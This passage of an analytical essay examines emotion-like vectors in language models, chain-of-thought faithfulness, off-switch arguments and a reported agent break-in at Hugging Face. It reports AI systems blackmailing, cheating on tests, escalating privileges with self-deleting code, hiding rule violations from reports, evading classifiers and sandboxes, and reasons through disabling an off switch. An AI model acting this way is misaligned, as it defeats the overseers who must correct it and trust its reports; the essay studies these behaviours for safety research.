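| People | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

In this game, people's decisions to punish depended more on cost than on the emotions they reported, but three of the four models relied much more on emotion. The exception was GPT-3.5, the oldest model. Its reported emotions had little effect, and it punished more often when punishment was more expensive. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gave more weight to cost than the other two did, but they also relied more on emotion.

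A model's report of anger is poor evidence that it feels angry, but the report can still help predict what the model will do. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues left out the questions about emotion, and the models punished less often. They interpret this as evidence that an emotion-like state causes the models to punish.

A simpler possibility is that once a model has written −80 for its feelings about a split, the number itself makes punishment a more likely continuation of the text. In another version, people who solved a maths problem instead punished less than people who rated their emotions, but Liu and colleagues didn't run that comparison on models. For the models, we can't tell whether the question had to be about emotion or whether any extra question about the split would have had the same effect.

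The models' indifference to cost may also have little to do with emotion. Each point was worth only 0.01 yuan to a person, but nothing to a language model. The experiment gives good evidence that reported emotion predicts the models' choices, but weaker evidence about what happens inside them. The steering experiments on Claude provide some of that missing evidence, since they changed the model's internal state directly and did not ask it for a report.

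### Adding emotion to the list of factors

Steering doesn't make a model's decision any less computational, but it does affect which factors a good explanation has to include.

Suppose an engineer tries to predict the rate of blackmail using only the facts in the emails: the company is about to replace Alex, only seven minutes remain and the officer has a secret. These facts are the same whether or not someone steers the model, so the engineer has to predict the same rate in both cases. If the true rates are 22% without steering and 72% with it, and half the runs are steered, the best single prediction is 47%, which is wrong by 25 percentage points for both groups. An engineer who also knows how active the "desperate" vector is could predict the rates much more accurately.

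In ordinary use, without steering, a language model computes its emotion activations from the same text as everything else it computes. Anyone who could follow the whole computation could explain the model's choice without treating desperation as a separate factor. But people want a short list of factors, and a measure of desperation could summarize a deadline, several failed attempts and a shrinking budget in one number.

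It is less clear how much this would improve predictions about runs without steering. The experiments show that the vector can change the model's choice, but they do not show how much it contributed to the original 22% blackmail rate. The rate fell to 0% under the opposite steering, which suggests that the vector contributed something, but a strong push towards calm might also prevent blackmail that had a different cause.

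Even when the list includes emotion, the effects of its items are harder to predict than those of the delivery robot's penalties. A bigger penalty for collisions always makes that robot more cautious, but strengthening the language model's anger representation increased blackmail only up to a point, after which the model did another kind of harm instead. An engineer would have to measure each effect separately.

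Critics on social media also objected to the wording, according to The Decoder, accusing Anthropic of treating technical functions as if they were human experiences. Anthropic had anticipated this criticism when it announced the study, arguing that "desperate" refers to a specific pattern of activity that researchers can measure and that affects behaviour. This defence is good as long as the word helps people predict what the model will do. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may instead track kinds of situation that people describe in emotional language. Even then, an explanation that left out the vectors would miss something that affects the decision.

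### Monitoring, and the risk of concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues propose measuring emotion vectors during a model's training or use. A sudden rise in desperation or panic could prompt a closer check of the model's behaviour. They think this might work better than a list of forbidden behaviours, since desperation can lead to many kinds of misconduct and nobody can list them all in advance.

Such an alarm would need careful design, because the vectors also respond to other people's emotions. A model that answers letters from tenants facing eviction could set it off repeatedly. Measuring the vectors only while the model writes its own reasoning and replies could help, but some alarms would still be false. In one coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed how much of its token allowance it had used. As The Transmitter reports, the model then decided to work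 more efficiently, which was a sensible response. The alarm could also miss misconduct that doesn't involve desperation, such as the increase in blackmail when researchers reduced the "nervous" vector.

Developers might prefer to prevent the problem by making models calmer. Anthropic's researchers suggest teaching models not to associate failed software tests with desperation, and choosing pretraining texts in which people stay resilient under pressure and show empathy without losing their composure. But The Transmitter notes that activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" representations also led Claude to agree with users' false statements. A model that endorsed a user's dangerous plan would be unsafe even if it never blackmailed anyone.

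Sofroniew and colleagues warn against training models simply to stop expressing emotion. This might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them, and the model could then start hiding other things that developers need to know. The team didn't test this prediction, but the calm-sounding cheating shows that a "desperate" representation can affect a model's conduct without appearing in its text. Rewarding models only for sounding calm could make such cases more common and remove one of the few warning signs an ordinary user can see.

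## Whether the representations track emotions or situations

An alarm for desperation is useful only if desperation, or something closely tied to it, causes the misconduct that developers want to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives reasons to doubt that it always does. Anthropic's researchers applied emotion vectors to this model, as they had to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in one set of experiments the vectors for unpleasant emotions made the model safer.

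### Relaxed and destructive

These experiments concerned unauthorised actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files without being asked or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers took real coding sessions, cut them off just before a destructive step, and steered an earlier version of the model as it continued from there.

| What the researchers strengthened | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
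|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Traits of careful workers, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The pattern also appeared without steering. Just before a destructive action, the positive emotion vectors were on average more active, and the others less active, than at similar points where the model stopped to think.

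Anthropic found the result somewhat unexpected. Its researchers suspect that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks, much as people in a low mood tend to ruminate. This complicates the advice to make models calmer. Strengthening "calm" in Sonnet 4.5 reduced blackmail, but strengthening "peaceful" in Mythos Preview led to more damage. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and the kinds of misconduct differ, but a developer who relied on the Sonnet 4.5 result could make another model more destructive.

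### Desperation and a wrong proof

In other sessions, the "desperate" vector behaved much as it had in Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried anyway, and the "desperate" vector grew more active as its attempts failed. Then the model set the free variables to zero, which made the statement trivial, and the activation dropped. This is like claiming that *x*² is at least as large as *x* for every number after checking only *x* = 0, when the claim is false for *x* = ½.

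The model went over this approach 56 times. The "desperate" representation spiked again when the model expressed doubt that the approach would work. Towards the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

In another session, the tool that ran the model's commands returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, in some of which it tried to pass results out through file names or internet address lookups. The "frustrated" representation peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model wrote and rewrote an apology for being unable to answer. A rise in "desperate" can therefore precede an admission of failure as well as a bogus answer.

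The researchers only observed the vectors in these two sessions, so the readings show when things happened but not what caused them. The evidence that desperation can cause cheating comes from the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5.

### Two cover-ups

In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Anthropic has not seen this in the final version.

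One of these models needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with greater privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. It included a comment in the code with a harmless reason for the deletion.

In the other case, the model had been told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. A search that was accidentally too broad displayed the answer anyway. The model submitted that answer without mentioning the search, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

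The researchers examined both episodes using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of directions at a time. These directions are the features, and unlike emotion vectors, they are labelled only after the network has learned them. During the cover-ups, features labelled as strategic manipulation and concealment or avoiding suspicion were active.

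A second tool, the activation verbaliser, is a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, though it sometimes invents details. It described the self-deleting code as "cleanup to avoid detection". Peiris points out that Anthropic reported no emotion readings for either episode.

### Few options left, or somebody watching

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, thinks the model may represent situations rather than emotions. Its activations might record how few options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. The model would then do what usually comes next in that situation. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector made from stories about desperate characters would partly match the model's representation of having no way out. The emotion vectors would capture only the part of the representation that emotional language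 describes.

Suppose a model represents its situation with two numbers, one for how few options it has left and one for how closely someone is watching. Desperate characters have usually run out of options, so the "desperate" vector points along the first axis. A model stuck on an impossible task might be at (5, 0), which gives a "desperate" reading of 5. A model that has plenty of options but is hiding a violation from its supervisor might be at (0, 5), which gives a reading of 0 even though the supervisor needs to know about the violation.

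Steering with "desperate" would still change behaviour in this example, because it raises the first number. The steering experiments alone therefore can't show whether the model represents desperation or a lack of options. Adding more emotion vectors would help the supervisor only if some of them pointed partly in the direction of the second number. Researchers chose the 171 emotions from human vocabulary, and they may not cover everything relevant to safety.

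### How far the evidence supports her

Peiris notes that paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on destructive actions. Since one is an emotion and the other a personality trait, she suggests that both put the model into a situation that calls for care. But Anthropic's explanation also covers this result, since both made the model reason more before acting, and they could share that effect without having much else in common.

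She also argues that hope and satisfaction make no sense as emotions when the proof is wrong and nothing has been achieved. In her view, the readings followed the model's progress from being stuck, to having a plan, to presenting finished work. She may be right, but students often hand in wrong proofs with satisfaction. People's emotions depend on what they believe, and a functional emotion could likewise depend on the model's own assessment. The drop in "desperate" when a shortcut appears also fits both accounts, since a desperate person might be relieved to find a way to cheat. The episode does show that developers can't treat a "satisfied" reading as a sign of correct work.

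Steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating while the text stayed composed, but this does not settle the question either. Peiris expects a model driven by desperation to sound desperate, but people can be desperate and hide it. She first describes the result correctly, but later in her note she reverses it, writing that the steering changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour.

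Anthropic's study of which tasks its models prefer supports her better. Four models chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600, mostly everyday requests, and the researchers measured the emotion vectors just before each model began a task. In all four, preference correlated with how intense the emotions were (0.35 to 0.43). The correlation with how pleasant they were was weak and inconsistent (−0.14 to 0.22). For Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three vectors most closely associated with preferred tasks. When Mythos Preview had to choose the more helpful task, the closest association was with "desperate".

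Anthropic interprets Opus 4.6's readings as heightened engagement, which is more plausible than the model liking work that enrages it. Anthropic also notes that many preferred tasks involve hard problems or people in difficulty. One of Mythos Preview's favourites was helping a desperate business owner who had missed a loan deadline while in hospital. A vector's label can therefore be a poor description of the model's own state. This doesn't show that the model's activations are organised around the situational features Peiris lists.

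More broadly, she objects that the emotional account offers no single explanation for all three findings. Positive emotions accompany destruction, desperation accompanies cheating, and concealment may involve no emotion at all. She argues that if researchers can attach a different emotion to each kind of misconduct after the fact, no result could prove them wrong.

However, negative emotions affect people's behaviour in different ways. Fear can make a driver check the brakes twice, while desperation can make him drive without working brakes. There is no reason to expect all negative emotions to have the same effect on a model. Peiris's own hypothesis is also too flexible as it stands, because almost any behaviour fits some situation in the training text. To test it properly, researchers would have to specify in advance which situations lead to which behaviour.

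### Running both tools on the same episodes

Peiris proposes a test that Anthropic could run with its existing tools and records. Researchers would measure the emotion vectors during the two cover-ups and compare them with the sparse autoencoder features. For the self-deleting code, they could also track the change between stages, because the verbaliser's output described excitement while the model was devising the exploit but used only strategic terms once the model began hiding it.

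| Emotion readings while the concealment features are active | Consequence for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Flat throughout | An emotion alarm would miss this kind of misconduct, so developers would have to monitor concealment directly |
| Raised while the model builds the exploit, then flat | An alarm might give an early warning but would miss the cover-up |
| Clearly changed throughout | An alarm could work, provided honest work doesn't produce the same readings |

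Developers would learn more from the test about monitoring than about what the vectors represent. Flat readings would show that emotion vectors don't detect concealment, but "desperate" might still be a real functional emotion that matters for cheating. Raised readings wouldn't refute Peiris either, because a vector for nervousness could partly match a representation of being watched. Two episodes are also too few to estimate how often an alarm would fail.

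Her second test applies the sparse autoencoder to the failed tasks. If features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector or together with it, she would conclude that desperation only accompanies the cheating. But the timing can't establish this, because thinking of a forbidden shortcut might increase desperation, which might then make the model more likely to use the shortcut.

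A steering experiment could separate the two explanations more clearly. Researchers could remove from the "desperate" vector everything it shares with features for having few options, then steer with the rest. If cheating no longer increased, the features for having few options probably caused the earlier increase. Peiris acknowledges that describing the model's representations correctly would take experiments of this kind.

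A simpler check compares the directions of the vectors. Anthropic did this for a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", which was active while the model searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. The ten closest emotion vectors all represented unpleasant, intense emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Their cosine similarity to the feature was only about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Any one of these vectors therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). Peiris asks for the same calculation for the concealment features, which would need no new experiment.

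Both weakening this feature and moderately strengthening it also made the model less likely to search for credentials, an effect its label does not suggest. Weakening it apparently kept the model from generating the idea, while strengthening it made the model more often identify the task as unsafe and refuse. Sparse autoencoder features therefore need testing by steering as much as emotion vectors do.

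### A bored model that cheated

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case close to what Peiris had in mind. During most of the model's post-training, the researchers ran probes, including some for emotions, on every transcript. They then examined suspicious cases with the natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that translates activations into words.

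A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a coding session in which the finished solution was in the project's history and no rule barred the model from looking at it. The model copied from the solution, justified this as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the copying in its final report. The translated activations referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just "matching the grader".

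An emotion reading can therefore lead investigators to a concealed shortcut. But the emotion in this case was boredom, which nobody would have predicted, and a monitor that looked only for desperation might have missed it. We also can't infer from this example how many cover-ups cause no change in emotion probe readings, because the researchers found this one through an emotion probe.

The same study gives a reason not to treat sparse autoencoders as the standard for checking emotion vectors. The researchers could not use them to detect when the model was aware of being graded, although other tools had detected this. They suspect that the autoencoders lacked the right features or that the researchers themselves misinterpreted the features that were there. An inactive concealment feature therefore doesn't prove that the model is concealing nothing.

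More episodes suitable for the test may be available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Researchers outside Anthropic could run a similar comparison on open models, such as the Gemma models in which others have found emotion directions.

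### What psychologists expect an emotion to do

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, object to "functional emotions" for other reasons. They argue that an emotion has at least two functions: to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a person thinks and acts in response.

The first function depends on what psychologists call appraisal. A person assesses whether an event is new, whether it matters to her, whether she can control it and who caused it, so the same roller coaster may frighten one passenger and delight another. Goldenberg and Gross see partial support for this function in Claude, since its representations respond to context. But they think a fixed vector for each emotion fits poorly with brain research, in which fear produces different patterns of activity in different people and on different occasions. To them, Claude's vectors look more like learned concepts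 of emotions than like emotions.

The objection is fair if someone takes the existence of a vector as proof of an emotion, but it doesn't show that Claude's states are uniform. Each vector is an average over many stories, so it is a single direction however much the stories differ. Researchers would have to examine the variation around the average to learn whether fear in one context resembles fear in another.

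Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence for the second function mixed, although their description is closer to a no. They find no narrowed attention or faster decisions in Claude, and point out that the network's computation has the same structure each time. But within that structure, a transformer recalculates attention for every text, so an emotion vector could in principle change what the model attends to. An experiment could test this by strengthening the "afraid" vector and measuring whether attention shifts towards words about danger.

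The results on destructive actions already provide some of the evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview reason less before acting, which at least resembles a faster decision. They might reasonably object that the vector only made the model less likely to start writing its reasoning, but the missing reasoning then affects everything the model does next. Their standard also requires the change to last and to affect several kinds of processing, which these experiments do not establish.

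### Factors nobody would have listed

Under appraisal theory, emotions and situations are less sharply divided than Peiris suggests. If human fear consists partly of assessing a situation as threatening and hard to control, a representation of "few options left" could be part of an emotion. A more useful test is then which description better predicts what the model will do, and the present evidence doesn't settle that. Peiris has shown that the emotional labels can mislead, but not that her descriptions of situations predict the model's behavior better.

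If Peiris is right, it may be possible to explain a language model's decision without emotions. That would not show that the model simply weighs the facts of its task, as many people imagine, because its representation of its situation can differ from the facts. An engineer trying to predict whether a coding agent will cheat would probably start with its instructions, the difficulty of the task and the penalty for getting caught. Peiris's list would include how many ways forward the model represents itself as having, and whether it represents anyone as watching. In one session, Mythos 5 gave up an exhaustive search after a single query, and its translated activations referred to running out of tokens, although a counter showed that it had 2.43 million left.

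## What an agent's written reasoning shows about its decision

Most people who supervise an AI agent can't measure its activations, but they can often read its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. An agent choosing between two suppliers might write that the first is cheaper, that the second delivers sooner and that the customer is in a hurry, and then pick the second. This reasoning looks like the short list of factors people expect from a logical machine.

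An agent's written reasoning can affect its decision, because a language model processes its own earlier words as it produces the next ones. But the network also computes things that don't appear in the text. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the stated reasons caused the decision, and they have to test whether they did.

### Hints that models used without mentioning them

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether a model's written reasoning shows what decided its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends this test. The Anthropic researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Suppose a model answers B to an anatomy question, then switches to C when the researchers add that a professor believes the answer is C. Nothing else has changed, so the hint very probably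 caused the switch. If the chain of thought discusses nerves and muscles but never mentions the professor, it has left out that cause.

The team used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily a complete one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, sometimes led models to exploit hints more often, but their explanations mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

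Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a written hint moved a model to the suggested answer. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate well, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of hint.

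| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules and least often when they involved social pressure. Their written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal cheating than flattery. If a doctor mentions her own diagnosis when asking a model for a second opinion, the model may repeat it with reasons that look independent.

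These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference from the 2025 test to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found a rate of 59%. Young also applied a second method to the same texts, starting with a search for phrases such as "professor said", and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge often did not find that their reasoning relied on him. A supervisor who searches for key words may therefore find that a factor was mentioned without learning whether it decided the answer.

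Training models to reason at length seems to make them more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. But users who see only the final answer miss most of this benefit. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though they may leave it out simply because final answers usually omit the working.

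Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing it. If they cut it short or insert a mistake and the answer stays the same, the altered part probably had little influence on the answer. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied greatly from task to task.

For some problems, engineers can ensure that the written steps are the ones that produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues have a model translate the question into a short program, which an ordinary computer then runs to get the answer. We still don't know why the model wrote that particular program, and the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program.

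### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

An incomplete explanation can still reveal a dangerous plan. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought is useful to a monitor if it is informative about the behaviour the monitor is looking for, even if it doesn't reflect the model's whole computation.

Hints are also an unusually hard test, because a model can switch from B to C without working anything out in writing. Sabotage that takes many steps probably requires some written planning, so monitoring could still catch it even if models are often unfaithful on single questions. Suppose an agent has to take ten suspicious steps and its reasoning has a 25% chance of revealing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it reveals at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The real chance could be much lower, because a model that omits its motive once may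 omit it every time.

OpenAI says that reading chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The article also mentions a 2025 paper, written partly by OpenAI researchers, that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Training a model not to write down bad intentions, for example, might only teach it to hide them, and the same may apply to training it not to use emotional language. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

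We have good reason to stop an agent if its chain of thought is alarming, but an innocent chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Even a completely faithful chain of thought would show only the agent's reasons. Many people would be reassured if those reasons were calm and concerned only with the task.

### A machine that wants nothing

In Edge's *Caring Machines*, the neuroscientist Abigail Marsh argues that we have nothing to fear from a machine that can think but not feel. Deciding, she says, means wanting one outcome more than another, and wanting is an emotion. People can't calculate whether to have an apple or an orange, so they rely on wanting one more. Damasio's patient Elliot had lost this feeling and struggled with the simplest choices. Marsh compares him to people with severe depression who stay in bed for days because they don't expect to enjoy anything.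 In her view, a machine without feelings would be like them, able to solve problems but "forever bedbound".

Marsh thinks machines are unlikely to have feelings any time soon. If engineers do build one that feels, she wants it to care about others as well. She writes that sharks and dolphins can both feel, but only dolphins feel for others, and they often protect human swimmers.

She is right that a machine with nothing in it that ranks outcomes has no basis for acting, and might do nothing at all. But a machine doesn't have to rank outcomes the way human brains do. The delivery robot compares two numbers and drives on. Engineers could settle the choice of fruit by giving the apple 6 points and the orange 5. So a machine can choose and act without feeling. Whether it can also want without feeling depends on whether "wanting" means a conscious feeling or only ranking outcomes and acting on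 the ranking.

People give robots goals, and even a harmless goal can give a robot a reason to oppose us. This answers a reply Marsh could make, that such a robot has no reason to oppose us because it has no ambitions of its own.

### Fetching the coffee

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) considers a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once someone has turned it off, so it should try to prevent that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For both robots, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, one they pursue only because it helps them achieve another.

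Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, but if nobody does, it always succeeds. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it can disable the switch first without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1.0. A program that chooses the action with the highest expected reward will disable the switch, even though its calculation includes no fear and no reward for existing after the coffee arrives.

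The robot's decision to disable its off switch reduces completely to logic. Every step is arithmetic, the reward and the chance of being switched off explain the choice, and an engineer can prove that the robot will disable the switch whenever that chance is above zero. The decision is dangerous because of what the reward leaves out, yet the robot's chain of thought, if it wrote one, could be calm, faithful and one line long.

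The engineers could add a penalty of 0.2 for touching the switch. Disabling it would then be worth only 0.8, so the robot would leave it alone. But if the chance of a switch-off rose to 30%, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.7, so the robot would disable it. People are most likely to reach for the switch when a robot is misbehaving, which is when this penalty would fail. A penalty greater than 1 would keep the robot from disabling the switch at any probability, but the robot could still lock the kitchen door behind it to keep people out.

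### A robot that isn't sure what its owner wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different remedy. The robot tries to do what is best for its owner but is uncertain what that is, and it treats her use of the off switch as evidence.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that coffee would benefit its owner by 10 units and a 20% chance that it would harm her by 20, perhaps because of a medical condition. She knows which is true and will switch the robot off if coffee would harm her.

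| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Disables the switch and fetches the coffee | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Announces its plan and leaves the switch to her | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch to its owner. In the earlier example, being switched off just stopped the coffee from arriving, as a power cut would. Here the owner switches the robot off only when the coffee would have been a mistake, so disabling the switch would make the robot worse at its job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by disabling the switch. If the robot also thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly for her, leaving her the switch is strictly better than its other options.

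However, people make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether coffee would be good or bad for her, leaving the switch to her is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. Otherwise, the robot will disable the switch for her own good. Sometimes that would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that a robot can't always trust the human to be rational.

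The remedy also weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If the robot puts the chance that coffee is harmful at only 1%, acting at once is worth 9.7, and letting an owner who never makes mistakes decide whether to switch it off is worth 9.9. The robot will therefore override an owner who makes mistakes more than about 2% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot is right about the coffee, but if it is confident and wrong, it has the least reason to let its owner switch it off when she most needs to.

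Still, the result is valuable because it shows that rational choice doesn't always lead to self-preservation. Whether it does depends on what the designers tell the robot to maximise and how certain they let it be about what people want. The remedy would be harder to apply to a language model, because it has no single number that developers could inspect to see how uncertain it is. They would have to train the model to defer and then test whether it did.

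### How many goals lead to self-preservation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a wide range of goals would lead an intelligent agent to protect itself, preserve its goals, improve its abilities and acquire resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. He thinks it is a reason to fear that a superintelligent machine would by default lead to catastrophe.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices would then be more likely. Some desires clearly don't fit Bostrom's list. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or making herself more intelligent would delay the milk. Gallow proves that in any single decision between two options with different expected consequences,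 random desires are equally likely to favour either. He finds no general tendency towards self-preservation or acquiring resources.

He does find three weaker tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep her present desires and to choose actions that leave her more choices later. The last tendency appears, for example, when she is offered a different prize each day for five days and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires are random, the chance that she likes the first prize best is only one in five, so she waits four times out of five.

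An agent that tends to keep its choices open may risk its own survival to do so. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which leads to the same choice again if she survives. Random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to many further choices. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but doesn't by itself make catastrophe the default outcome.

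Others doubt parts of what Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether existing accounts of "promoting" a goal support dangerous convergence.

Gallow's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe from intelligence alone. It is a weaker reply to the coffee example, because people assign robots tasks rather than random desires, and most tasks remain unfinished if someone switches the robot off. His milk example has the same problem. Sia has no use for more resources, but she can't deliver the milk while switched off, so she would have a reason to disable the switch if she could do it quickly. Whether a particular robot would do so depends on its goal,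 the downsides and the alternatives. Gallow recommends careful empirical work on what future AI systems will desire, if they desire anything.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A July 2026 case provides some of that evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models got around the controls meant to isolate them while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards at the time.

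Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the program that scored them worked, not to steal the answers to the test. An earlier account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, describes them as breaking in to steal those answers.

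About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on a company. Because of a flaw in the test, many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents had already found a way to cheat but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked the company to solve that problem, but as METR understands it, the scorer made no such check.

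The investigators learned about these motives largely by reading the agents' chains of thought, which is a strong argument for keeping them readable. The hint experiments are a reason for caution, since the agents could have left out some motives. But their conduct supports the explanation, because most of their joint work in the day or so before the attack was also aimed at fooling the scorer. METR also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, which it describes as often unreliable.

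The motive fits the pattern of the coffee example. An agent had to satisfy the scorer to pass the test, so it wanted to know how the scorer worked, and the break-in was a way to find out. This does not require hatred of Hugging Face or a wish for power. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that some agents gave other reasons, such as obtaining resources they could share, and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

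The case also supports Gallow, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others rather than simply protecting themselves. The agents also didn't all reason in the same way. Many joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, but at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, as a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* pointed out on the forum LessWrong.

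Marsh's argument gives us little reason to feel safe. If the agents felt nothing, then machines without feelings can attack a company. If she is right that only a machine with feelings could have decided to do it, then such machines already exist.

METR's findings don't show whether anything like desperation contributed. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and relied mainly on what they wrote and did, not on measurements of emotion-like states in their activations. Some of the writing was emotional. When one agent discovered the others, its chain of thought began "OH MY GOD!" But such text doesn't establish a functional emotion, just as the vacuum robot's jokes about its charger didn't.

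Desperation may have influenced these agents' decisions without appearing in their written reasoning. Many of them faced impossible tasks, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 such tasks activated a "desperate" vector that could increase cheating without showing in the text. Researchers with access to OpenAI's models could run the transcripts through them again, measure similar vectors, and steer the models at the point where agents decided whether to join the attack. If reducing desperation made agents less likely to join, their written reasons had left out part of the cause.
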